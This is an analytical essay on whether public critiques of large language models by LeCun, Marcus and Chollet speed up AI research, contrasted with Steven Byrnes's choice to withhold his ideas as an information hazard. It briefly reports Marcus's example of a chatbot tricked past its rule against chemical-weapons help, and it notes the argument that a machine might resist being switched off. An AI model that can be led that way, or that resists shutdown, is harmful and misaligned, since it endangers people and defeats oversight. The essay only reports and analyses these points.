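# Why open critics of language models publish what they think is missing, and whether it has redirected AI research

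## The same doubt about language models, published by some and withheld by others

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained mainly to predict text. It starts as billions of adjustable numbers with random values. The network predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers to make that prediction slightly better. After enough repetitions, the network can continue an essay, answer a question or write a computer program. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score, and they connect the model to tools such as web search.

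Scaling means building larger networks, training them on more data and using more computing power, in the expectation that they will become more capable. Researchers disagree about whether scaling LLMs can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. An LLM skeptic thinks that even much-improved LLMs will not reach AGI. This view is fairly common. *François Chollet on why LLMs won’t scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a March 2025 report for which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 experts. Of those who responded, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. That figure is old for such a fast-moving field, and respondents may have meant quite different things by "current approaches".

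Some skeptics say openly what they think is missing. Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, argues that LLMs lack a world model, meaning an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes his argument. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), also says LLMs lack world models, but he means something closer to a database, a stable and explicit record of people, things and facts that the system updates as they change. François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, thinks that LLMs retrieve what they have memorised and cannot adapt to a truly unfamiliar problem, at least until someone puts them inside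 a search procedure. *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* reproduces his statement.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, shares their conclusion but keeps most of his reasons to himself. In April 2023 he posted *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), a long set of questions and answers about LLM skepticism, on LessWrong, a forum where many AI-safety researchers write. He declined to argue for his own view there, explaining in a footnote that he has "idiosyncratic grand ideas" about what powerful AI requires and where LLMs fall short. He reasoned that if the ideas are wrong, it is just as well that he does not spread them, and if they are right, they could bring about transformative AI, his term for AI that would radically change the world, a little sooner. He thinks the world is far from ready for it. He granted that publishing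 would have benefits but judged that the harms mostly outweigh them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. In Byrnes's case, the worry is that the information would help capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able rather than safer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, had shown similar caution in 2018, when it decided to keep most of its new results private by default.

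The dilemma in the footnote is simpler than the situation it describes. Researchers usually find out that an idea is wrong by publishing it, so withholding a wrong idea has a downside, at least for the person who goes on believing it. A correct idea hastens anything only if builders can use it and don't already have it. Byrnes wrote "marginally sooner", and how much sooner depends on exactly what a skeptic discloses.

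Some skeptics have little to disclose. Byrnes distinguishes people who have a theory of what transformative AI requires, and think that LLMs "just aren't built right" for it, from a second group. Those people find present systems unimpressive and expect data or computing power to run out before scaling makes up the difference. They mostly can't name a missing part that somebody might build, as a person with a theory could.

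Neither sort of skeptic has to claim that progress has stopped. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to his post regretting the word "plateau". He wrote that chess engines get stronger with each release but still won't take over the world, and that LLMs might likewise keep improving at some things while staying bad at others that matter more. Speaking in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun similarly conceded that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most of the real world is much harder to predict than language (reported in Chinese by 凤凰网, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), calls the programming assistant Claude Code genuinely impressive but obviously not AGI. These positions are more careful than a flat prediction of stagnation, and harder to refute, because a record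 score in mathematics would not contradict them.

### Two groups with a blurred border

Worry about AI does not neatly separate the open skeptics from the withholding skeptics, who keep some or all of their reasons private. Forlini (2026) interviewed LeCun, an open skeptic, for Fortune in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, and someone with zero concerns about extinction has no obvious reason to keep quiet about how to build better AI. But safety is part of his published case. He told the audience at Brown that a system that acts without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous. *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, transcribes part of a Paris talk in which he asked for systems that are controllable and safe by design and advised researchers not to work on LLMs.

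Marcus argues that trusting our lives to LLMs that lack explicit models puts us at risk. His example is a chatbot with hidden instructions that forbid it to help with chemical weapons. A simple trick was enough to make it write page after page about making a nerve agent. He says the chatbot cannot reliably follow the rule because it cannot connect the rule's words with any model of human biology or of its own conversation. If he is right, diagnosing what is missing contributes to safety, and withholding the diagnosis would leave people relying on a defective product.

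Critics who withhold their views seldom withhold everything. In the comments on his own post, Byrnes named one deficiency and said it was just one of many he believes in. He thinks that dangerous levels of ability require reinforcement learning in a central role, as in the brain, and that the fine-tuning LLM developers were then doing did not count. One commenter agreed that language models with their present architecture will never become AGI, and said that, like Byrnes, he did not want to talk about it too much. Another explained what he took to be the main thing GPT-4 lacked, but said that further details were probably best not discussed in public. Byrnes has disclosed more elsewhere. Another of his posts is titled *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, meaning that imitating people will not give a system the ability to go on learning.

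Nearly everyone in this debate discloses something, but they differ in how much detail they give. That detail largely determines how useful a disclosure is to people building AI systems.

### Four levels of diagnosis

A diagnosis is a claim about which ability or mechanism current systems lack. Skeptics use the word loosely, for anything from a list of silly mistakes to a plan for a new kind of machine. Chollet, for example, has followed one problem from the mistake to the plan.

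In 2019 Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. People find this easy, but LLMs struggled with it for years. According to *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, The Decoder's report on one of his talks, he designs these benchmarks to push research toward the field's open questions. Models grew enormously after 2019, but their scores hardly rose. The Decoder gives about 10 percent for GPT-4.5 and more than 95 percent for humans. The claim that a model fails on new puzzles is a **reported failure**, which anyone can check but which doesn't explain why the model fails.

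Chollet attributes the low scores to a missing ability, which is that LLMs cannot form new abstractions. He says an LLM stores many templates for familiar tasks but cannot assemble a new one when a task matches none of them. This is an interpretation of the scores. A model that reads text might also do badly on ARC because it has trouble recognizing a grid in a string of digits, and a developer who believed that would work on vision.

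A **proposed design** describes what kind of system would have the ability. Knoop and Chollet (2024) name theirs in the title of *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*. Program synthesis is an automated search for a computer program that reproduces a set of examples. There are too many possible programs to test them all, so in their design a neural network predicts which ones are likely to work and the search tests those.

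A **recipe** is a method specified well enough for others to build and test. A recipe for the grid puzzles would have to specify the language in which the system writes its programs, the data used to train the network, how the system ranks candidate programs, and how much it may search before giving up. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* reports that Chollet left Google and set up a laboratory called Ndea with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, to pursue the design, which suggests that they did not yet have a recipe.

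Much of the quarrel over whether skeptics have been right comes from confusing these levels. Scott Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, pointed out that most of the flaws on Marcus's published lists had quickly disappeared in newer versions of GPT. Marcus agreed that any given question was more likely to get a correct answer, but said the underlying problem, a lack of cognitive models of the world, remained. They can both be right, because Alexander was counting reported failures and Marcus was talking about a missing ability. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) supports Marcus with the example of a model that gave turn-by-turn directions in New York with near-perfect accuracy although it had formed no accurate internal map of the city. Still, if critics go on saying an ability is missing after every failure they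 cited as evidence has been fixed, their claim begins to look unfalsifiable.

Chollet has been more willing to change his view in response to a result. In January 2025, in a remark quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, he wrote that a system that passes the first version of ARC shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", something beyond memorised skill, though passing gives rather little evidence of how close the system is to human intelligence.

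The hazard of publishing mostly seems to grow with the level of detail, since a recipe saves a competitor years of work and a complaint about puzzles saves very little time. One exception, which matters for Chollet, is a failure reported as a public test with a score. Such a test gives every laboratory a target to train against, and it may well change what laboratories do more than a vague design does.

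### What would count as redirection

Byrnes's worry and the open skeptics' hopes both depend on the assumption that a published diagnosis can change what other people build. A diagnosis has redirected research if that change would otherwise have happened later or not at all. Nobody can rerun the last ten years with Marcus or LeCun silent, so evidence of redirection has to be indirect. That evidence is good when the work came after the diagnosis, its builders credit the diagnosis, no independent line of work explains it, and people or money moved toward it.

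The order of events is the easiest of these to establish and the least informative. A commenter under Byrnes's post recalls predicting in 2015 that the neural networks of the day lacked one main ingredient, a flexible way to route information depending on context. The transformer, the architecture behind today's LLMs, supplied it in 2017. Even if his memory is accurate, this gives no reason to think that his prediction played any part in the invention. A gap that a thoughtful outsider can see is usually also visible to people who work with the technology every day. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, was already in use for machine translation, and its developers had met the same limitation in their own work.

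Repetition makes the order of events even weaker evidence of influence. Marcus and Ernest Davis stressed world models in a 2019 book, and Marcus did so again in a 2020 article and has kept doing so since, so almost anything a laboratory builds now comes after his diagnosis. A critic who names many gaps will also see some of them closed whether or not anyone was listening, and people remember the ones that were closed.

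An acknowledgement is better evidence of a critic's influence. A paper may cite the critic for the idea, a developer may say in a talk where it came from, or a company may announce its result as a score on the critic's benchmark. Acknowledgements overstate influence when authors cite famous people out of courtesy for ideas they had anyway, and understate it when a company keeps its methods secret and so has no reason to credit anyone for them.

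Independent lines of work are the hardest influence to rule out, as the history of world models shows. Marcus traces the idea to the chess program that Alan Turing wrote in 1949 and to Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver of 1957, and he thinks Jürgen Schmidhuber was perhaps the first to press it for neural networks. By 2026 the idea had many backers, and *Goldman tackles AI's missing link* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described every AI "godfather" as racing to work it out. A laboratory that takes up world models now might owe the idea to any of these people or to none of them. Because the proposals differ, a system's design can sometimes settle whose version it follows. Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models* (2025) lists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, LeCun and Google as working on world models in slightly different ways, while Marcus wants humans to program some of the rules of the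 world into the system. A network that is trained on video and finds the rules for itself is much nearer to LeCun's proposal than to Marcus's.

People and money have also moved. AMI Labs had raised over a billion dollars by April 2026, and Chollet left a post he had held for ten years to start Ndea. But a critic who leaves to build his own idea has redirected the field only if he draws investors and staff who would otherwise have gone to LLMs, and some of the investors may have been backing LeCun's reputation more than his diagnosis. The sums are also comparatively small. LeCun told the audience at Brown that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, and by his own figures, his alternative had less than one percent of that behind it.

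## Gaps named before language models, and how long they took to close

Three earlier arguments about neural networks are old enough to show whether naming a gap helped researchers close it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks cannot compute some very simple functions. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks could not explain how people recombine concepts. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter worked out why networks that read long sequences learn so little from the beginning of them. People mostly remember a diagnosis if something came of it, so these three famous cases can't show how often named gaps get closed. Including catastrophic forgetting, a network's loss of old skills as it learns new ones, might make naming gaps look less useful.

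### The perceptron's missing learning rule

In its simplest form, a perceptron has a few input units connected directly to an output unit. The output unit multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and switches on if the total is above a threshold. A training rule corrects the weights after each mistake and will find weights that solve the problem if any exist.

Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* dealt with problems that no set of weights solves, so more training can't help. The classic example is "exclusive or", where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both inputs off, the total is zero and the output should stay off, so the threshold can't be below zero. Each input must switch the output on by itself, so each weight must be above the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights is also above the threshold, and the output wrongly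 comes on when both inputs are on.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output is enough to fix this. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) gives a version in which every connection from an input has a weight of 1. The added unit, called a hidden unit, has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. It then subtracts 2 from the total reaching the output unit, which has a threshold of 0.5. The output therefore switches on when one input is on, because the total is 1, but stays off when both are on, because the total is 2 minus 2, or 0.

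Minsky and Papert had pointed out, as Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge, that a large enough layer of hidden units can support any mapping from inputs to outputs. The difficulty was finding the weights. A training example supplies the correct output but no correct values for the hidden units, so the old learning rule cannot correct them. Minsky and Papert's guess about many-layered networks was an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", but they also called testing it an important research problem.

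Rumelhart and colleagues proposed a learning rule called backpropagation. The network computes an output, compares it with the correct one, and sends the errors backwards along the same connections. To calculate a hidden unit's error, the rule multiplies the error of each unit it feeds by the weight of the connection, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's own response. The slope measures how much the unit's output would change if its input changed slightly. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces the network's error. A hard threshold has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would reduce the error signal to zero, so they had to replace the threshold with a smooth curve.

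Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had this diagnosis in mind. They quoted the passage about sterility at length and wrote that they had "answered Minsky and Papert's challenge". The short version in Nature, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), has only four references, one of which is *Perceptrons*. They did not find the kind of theorem guaranteeing success that Minsky and Papert had speculated about. Backpropagation can get stuck on poor weights, but they argued from simulations that this seldom matters in practice.

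The gap took about sixteen years to close, from the book to the 1985 report, and it isn't obvious that naming it saved any time. People who wanted to use hidden layers would soon have discovered that they couldn't train them. Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, calls the training of multilayer networks a "reverse salient", the lagging part that holds back the rest of a technology. By 1985 researchers were trying several ways around it. Rumelhart and colleagues mention networks whose hidden units compete with one another, networks whose hidden units are chosen in advance by the designer, and Boltzmann machines, which rely on randomness and have to settle into equilibrium twice. David Parker had independently derived a rule similar to theirs, and Yann LeCun, now one of the open critics, had studied a roughly similar one. With so many people working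 on the problem, losing any one of them would probably have caused only a short delay.

The pessimistic part of the diagnosis may have done some harm. Many readers took the proofs to mean that neural networks in general had no future, although the proofs didn't address whether a network with hidden layers could learn. Symbolic AI, the rival approach based on explicit symbols and rules, was also gaining funding and authority, so the book wasn't solely responsible for the years of neglect.

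### Why error signals vanish

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries some of its activity forward from each step to the next. Backpropagation trains the network by sending the error back through every step and multiplying it by a weight and a slope at each one, so these factors compound over the length of the sequence.

If each factor is 0.9, about 35 percent of the signal is left after ten steps and about 0.003 percent after a hundred. The signal shrank even faster in conventional networks, because the slope of their S-shaped response curve is never more than 0.25. With a weight of 1, less than a millionth of the signal is left after ten steps. Factors above 1 make the signal grow instead. At 1.1 per step, it reaches nearly 14,000 times its original size after a hundred steps, and the weights swing wildly.

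This signal is the gradient, which measures how the error would change if a given weight changed. When it vanishes, the network can't learn long-range connections. Suppose the last word of a long sentence depends on the first, and the network gets the last word wrong. Training will adjust the weights based on how they handled the last few words, and hardly at all on how they handled the first.

Hochreiter analysed this problem in his 1991 diploma thesis, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996) repeated the argument in *Long Short-Term Memory* before presenting their solution. The analysis also shows why two obvious remedies fail. A higher learning rate enlarges every adjustment equally, so recent items still outweigh distant ones. Larger weights push the units towards the flat ends of the S-shaped curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight rises.

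The formula suggests a remedy of its own. Since the signal shrinks when the factor is below 1 and blows up when it is above 1, the factor should be exactly 1. For a single unit connected to itself, that means

slope × weight = 1.

For an error to stay the same size as it passes back through a unit, whatever the unit's input, the unit's response has to be a straight line. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used the simplest case, a unit that copies its own value from one step to the next with a weight of 1. An error can travel back through it for any number of steps without changing size. They named this the "constant error carrousel".

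By itself, the unit worked badly except on simple problems. The same incoming weight had to let useful items in and keep later, irrelevant ones out, and these demands conflicted. The outgoing weight had a similar conflict between using the stored value and keeping it from disturbing other units. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added gates, small units that learn when to let values in and out. The resulting design, long short-term memory (LSTM), could connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

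The journal version of the LSTM paper came out in 1997, six years after the thesis whose diagnosis it plainly used. Schmidhuber's own history, *Deep Learning* (2020), dates the basic insights behind LSTM to 1991, though he has an obvious interest in an early date.

That is weaker evidence for the value of publishing than it seems, because Hochreiter co-invented LSTM and would have known his own analysis even if he had never shown it to anyone. Other researchers could also have soon learned about the problem from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who presented a very similar analysis in 1994.

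The transformer of 2017 is a better test of whether the diagnosis helped others, but the answer is less clear. Its attention mechanism lets each position in a sequence draw directly on other positions instead of passing information along step by step, so an error at the end of a passage can reach the beginning without going through everything in between. This removes the long chain of multiplications over time that Hochreiter had analysed 26 years earlier. But according to KubeDojo's *The Recurrent Bottleneck*, an unsigned online history, the designers' central argument was about speed. A recurrent network has to finish one step before it starts the next, which wastes hardware that can do many calculations at once. Builders who wanted faster training had a good reason to drop recurrence whether or not they cared about vanishing gradients, so the 1991 analysis deserves at most part of the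 credit.

### Thirty-five years of arguing about systematicity

Someone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this kind of connection between abilities systematicity and considered it a basic fact about minds. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain why symbolic systems have it by default. A symbolic system represents "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" with one symbol for introducing and one for each person, arranged in a structure, so it can rearrange the same symbols to represent "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". A neural network may represent the first sentence as a pattern of activity with no separate part that stands for Bill, in which case it isn't guaranteed to be able to represent the second.

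Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint was about explanation more than behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences, covering every way that two people can see each other or themselves. A system could store all four in a list and make no mistakes, but the list would not explain why no speaker knows just three. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to using networks as the hardware for a symbolic mind. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) quotes them as accepting that a network can "perfectly well implement a Classical architecture". Fodor and Pylyshyn described the missing property with some care and pointed to a kind of system that has it, but they did not suggest how a network might learn it.

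Other researchers took up the challenge. Paul Smolensky, one of their main opponents, agreed that it would take considerable ingenuity to make networks do what symbolic systems do automatically. He proposed representing each word and each grammatical role as a list of numbers, then combining the lists mathematically so that the network could keep track of who did what. In 2023 Lake and Baroni said in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that they had met the challenge with a small standard transformer and no added symbolic machinery.

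They changed how the network was trained, giving it 100,000 short episodes, each with its own miniature language in which nonsense words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. In one language "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so that "dax fep" means three red circles. In the next episode the words could mean other things, so memorising meanings was useless and the network had to infer them from a few examples supplied with each question. Its weights stayed fixed during testing.

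Lake and Baroni set the same kind of task to 25 people, who gave the systematic answer 80.7 percent of the time. The network averaged 82.4 percent when it sampled its answers, and its most systematic version got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer. In an existing test, a network sees "jump" only on its own during training and then has to carry out instructions such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". The error rate was 99.27 percent with ordinary training and 0.22 percent with the new training. This is strong evidence that training alone can produce a good deal of systematic behaviour. But the network failed every time a test required longer outputs than it had been trained on, or certain new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni reported these failures themselves and said that their method does not extend to tasks unlike those in training.

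Woydt and colleagues later examined the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. Ignoring which word stood for which colour or operation, they found that 179 of the episodes used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training. The network could therefore have got many answers right by recognising a familiar pattern. On its worst episode, it confused "twice" with "thrice" and got only 41 percent of its answers right.

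Goodale and Mascarenhas wrote 100 new instructions in the same miniature language that Lake and Baroni had used to compare the network with people. The network handled 51 of them perfectly, whichever words and colours they used, and never got 25 of them right. On one instruction its accuracy was 62 percent when the new colour was green and 16 percent when it was yellow, although the colour should make no difference. It could learn a word for "repeat" if the number of repetitions was between two and eight, but not if it was one or nine. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a fresh network without any examples of four repetitions, it couldn't reliably fill in the missing case. It's hard to imagine an adult who can repeat something three times and five times but not four. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better than the network, but they did not give people the new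 tests.

Some evidence points the other way. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a network that, after similar training, correctly handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its study examples. Like people, it did better when the examples came in blocks than when they were mixed. Networks can learn to recombine things in a narrow setting, and the debate is now about how far this extends.

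Researchers also disagree about what would count as success. Woydt and colleagues think that a training method that reliably made networks systematic would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism. Goodale and Mascarenhas would also want an explanation of why such networks must be systematic, which even a network that never made a mistake would not provide.

Meanwhile, LLMs became fluent before anyone had settled the matter. Lake and Baroni's preliminary tests in 2023 suggested that systematicity was still a problem for GPT-4, which scored 58 percent on their task, according to Goodale and Mascarenhas. GPT-4 is now an old model, and we can infer little about its successors from that result. But developers built very useful systems before anyone could show that the gap had closed, so a critic can be right that an ability is missing and still be wrong to expect no progress without it.

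### Explaining a failure and naming an ability

Hochreiter's diagnosis was a much more useful guide for designers than Fodor and Pylyshyn's. He identified a number that was wrong and showed what it should be, and designers could change both of the things that determined it. Fodor and Pylyshyn named an ability that a good system would have. Someone who agreed with them might add explicit symbols, find a new way to combine lists of numbers, change the training or just make the network larger. Smolensky's approach was very different from Lake and Baroni's, though they all accepted roughly the same challenge.

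The perceptron case contains both kinds of diagnosis. The proof about "exclusive or" shows exactly which requirements on the weights conflict, and a hidden unit resolves the conflict by adding another term to the sum. Minsky and Papert already knew of that fix. They had no comparable explanation of what prevented the hidden units from being trained. They could only point out that a learning rule was missing, and finding one took sixteen years.

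Three cases are too few to tell whether a mathematical explanation speeds up the repair or whether some problems are simply easier both to explain and to fix. A memory that keeps its contents for a thousand steps is a much more limited goal than a mind that can recombine any of its concepts. Even the LSTM needed more than its formula, since the gates came from studying why the first attempt failed.

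Most published complaints about LLMs name abilities the models lack. LeCun, writing about world models, and Chollet, writing about new abstractions, both describe what a better system would do, but neither description includes an equation that shows where current systems go wrong.

### How much time a correct name saves

A made-up example shows when naming a gap is valuable. Suppose that AI systems lack one ingredient and researchers have ten candidates for it. Testing each candidate takes 3 months, and building the right one into a working system takes another 60 months.

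A single team that tests the candidates in random order might find the right one on the first try or the tenth. On average it needs 5.5 tests, which take 16.5 months, and it finishes building after 76.5 months. If a critic correctly names the ingredient, the team still spends 3 months testing it and 60 months building, so it finishes after 63 months. This saves 13.5 months, or about 18 percent of the total.

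With ten teams, each can test a different candidate. One finds the answer after 3 months and finishes building the system after 63, the same as it would have with the critic's help. If the critic had named the answer, the other nine teams would have saved 27 team-months of testing, but the system would have arrived no earlier.

These figures assume that the right candidate is on the list, that all ten look equally promising, and that tests are always accurate. Under those assumptions, a single team that starts with the wrong candidate on a critic's advice finishes only 1.5 months later on average than it otherwise would, so a critic is worth hearing if they are right more than one time in ten. But if the team trusts the critic enough to skip the test, it may spend 60 months building the wrong thing.

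Naming what is missing is much more useful if the right candidate was on nobody's list. The single team then has ten failures after 30 months and no idea what to try next. The ten teams are in the same position after 3 months, and adding teams doesn't help if they all work from the same list. Being told the right candidate might save either of them years. It is also more useful when a misleading test has made a team rule out the right candidate, because the team then needs somebody to tell it to look again. Hidden units were the right idea, but they would have looked like a failure in 1969 because the rule for training them was missing.

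Naming a gap also saves a larger share of the time when building is quick. If building takes 6 months instead of 60, the single team expects to need 22.5 months without the critic and 9 months with the critic, which is 60 percent less. The ten teams still save no time.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put the value of a name higher, writing in 2018 that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". He was writing about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In the example, a name saves a single team half its time only if building takes 10.5 months or less.

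But the example doesn't fully fit Soares's argument, because he was thinking of people who are too confused to draw up a list. He compares their situation to the early study of electromagnetism. Michael Faraday had good intuitions about it but could convey them only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read his work and expressed the same ideas in three lines of mathematics. Soares thinks this kind of formal statement lets a field build quickly. The claim that "LLMs lack a world model" doesn't yet have the mathematical precision of Hochreiter's formula.

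## Why the open critics publish

LeCun, Chollet and Marcus all gain from publishing what they think LLMs lack, and those gains might have kept them publishing whatever they thought about the dangers of AI. Indifference to danger would be the simplest explanation, and it fits LeCun fairly well, but it doesn't fit Marcus at all, because in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models. Chollet has argued against one particular danger, a runaway increase in machine intelligence, and has since made clear that he wants AGI to arrive sooner.

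### LeCun on secrecy and self-deception

LeCun became the founding director of Facebook's AI research laboratory, now Meta's FAIR, in 2013 and championed open science there for more than ten years. He explained the case for openness most fully after he left, in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, interviewed him.

LeCun mainly argues that researchers who keep their work secret fool themselves. He told Manyika that "if an advance is not published, it's not research". He had seen ideas in industrial laboratories rise through management and come to look amazing because nobody had challenged or checked them. He admits that peer review is imperfect and feels brutal, but thinks it can catch this kind of mistake.

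LeCun also thinks that new ideas need other people's money and computers. His example is a PhD student at an obscure university who has tried an idea on one small dataset and can't afford a bigger test. If the student publishes, someone with more resources may take up the idea, and a company may eventually invest in it. He says this can take five to thirty years, and that deep learning went through the same process.

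Once deep learning worked, companies adopted it quickly. By LeCun's account, nearly every speech recogniser on a mobile phone used a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing that networks helped. Carmakers put convolutional networks, the image-recognition design he is best known for, into automatic braking systems, which he credits with a 40 percent reduction in frontal collisions in Europe. He is proud of this, and someone with that history will naturally see faster AI as a good thing. The same history is also fairly good evidence for Byrnes's worry that publishing can speed up what companies build, although those papers explained how to build something and not just what was missing.

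Manyika raised the objections that companies and governments make to open science, including safety. LeCun accepted that researchers might set a higher bar for publishing work close to deployment. But he said the more secretive a group becomes, the more it slows itself down, and that a problem someone can solve in secret probably wasn't very difficult. He called claims that ten people working in secret will produce AGI within a few years "complete BS". He thinks human-level AI still needs several conceptual breakthroughs, and that nobody has a monopoly on good ideas.

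This argument works well against a company that hopes to win by keeping its ideas secret, but poorly against Byrnes, who wants the slowdown. If AGI requires the whole scientific community to exchange ideas, then a researcher who withholds a good one does delay AGI slightly, which LeCun considers a drawback of secrecy and Byrnes would consider the benefit. They also disagree about how many people the final stage requires. Byrnes thinks that once an approach better than LLMs is visibly working, a few people could take it beyond human ability, so he sees the stage of obscure early papers as the slow part and the best time to withhold ideas.

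LeCun sees no need for delay because he doesn't expect people to lose control. He has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, but he compares them to PhD students with a human adviser. Even if the machines are better at solving individual problems, he said, "we will still be their boss". He acknowledged that PhD students are supposed to become independent. He thinks machines won't, because people use these tools to help themselves and will go on choosing what the tools work on. That is what the builders intend, but people who fear extinction doubt that a system more capable than its builders would keep to their intentions.

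LeCun has long argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and isn't part of intelligence, so engineers need not build it in. The usual reply is that a machine could cause the same trouble without any such urge, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and hard to achieve once the machine is switched off. LeCun's answer depends on the controls he proposes to build into his machines, which need a closer look than his remarks about bosses.

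He gave his account of openness after starting a company that recruits scientists partly by letting them publish. The account may therefore be neater than his actual motives in 2013, although he did run an open laboratory for all those years.

### Chollet wants AGI sooner, and in public

In 2017 Chollet published the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a scenario in which an AI improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and soon far surpasses human intelligence. Chollet's summary of his case, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, begins by claiming that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In his view, most human intelligence is stored in civilisation, outside individual brains.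 He also argued that people's environment currently limits what they can achieve more than their brains do, so a much better brain in the same surroundings would soon run into the same limits.

Chollet was arguing about a scenario, not about whether to publish. But if he was right, publishing is less hazardous, because even a correct recipe for AGI would produce gradual gains, and people would have time to notice problems and respond.

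The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that the essay had left him "profoundly annoyed". Chollet relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats brute-force search on randomly chosen problems. Aaronson pointed out that the problems people care about are far from random, so the theorem implies very little about the limits of AI. Chollet also claimed that people of extraordinary intelligence don't get correspondingly extraordinary results, and Aaronson cited von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. He did find some of the essay's criticisms valuable.

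Chollet wanted better opponents, judging by two of his tweets, and he got one in MIRI, which thought an intelligence explosion was a real danger. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published in December 2017, opens with those tweets. In one, he advised people not to be too attached to their views, since some of them are probably wrong. In the other, he asked whether getting only insults and "braindead arguments" in reply proves a writer right, or only reflects who argues online.

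Chollet had argued that AGI would be less alarming than people feared. By 2024 he and Mike Knoop had also launched the ARC Prize, a competition with more than a million dollars in prizes for programs that solve his grid puzzles. According to the competition's website, quoted in Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*, the organisers wanted to "redirect more AI research focus" towards designs that might lead to AGI, and to make sure that important breakthroughs "do not remain a trade secret at a big corporate AI lab". They would pay only entrants willing to release their code.

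Chollet made the same complaint in an interview, saying that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He blamed it for ending the open publication of frontier research and for drawing everyone into work on LLMs. The number is a guess, and nobody can measure the delay. Bringing AGI forward is one of Chollet's stated aims, whereas Byrnes fears that a diagnosis might have that effect. Anyone who shared Byrnes's fears and believed Chollet's estimate would therefore welcome the delay.

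In his 2017 essay, Chollet said that the environment was a bottleneck, which is hard to reconcile with his hopes for Ndea, the company he announced in January 2025. Ndea wants to compress the next hundred years of scientific progress into fifty, or perhaps ten, and says on its website that the world deserves "every possible direct, unique attempt to build AGI". At the launch, The Decoder reported, Chollet described the goal as AI that learns at least as efficiently as people and can "keep improving over time with no bottlenecks in sight".

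Chollet might reconcile the two by saying that a machine can keep learning indefinitely without an intelligence explosion, because experiments would still take time. Founders also tend to exaggerate when they announce companies, although he gave himself only a "small but real chance" of success. Still, a century of science in ten years is a tenfold acceleration. If he now thinks that is possible, he has given up much of the argument that made publishing look safe.

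### Marcus warns the public and advises the builders

Marcus worries that people rely on AI that they shouldn't trust. *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Davis, is subtitled *Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later he testified to a United States Senate subcommittee and called for independent oversight of AI companies.

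He can sign such a letter and keep publishing without contradiction, because the danger he describes comes from unreliable systems already in use. Millions of people consult chatbots without knowing how or when the chatbots fail. Legislators deciding whether to regulate these systems need to know that too, and an expert who calls them untrustworthy but won't explain why isn't much help.

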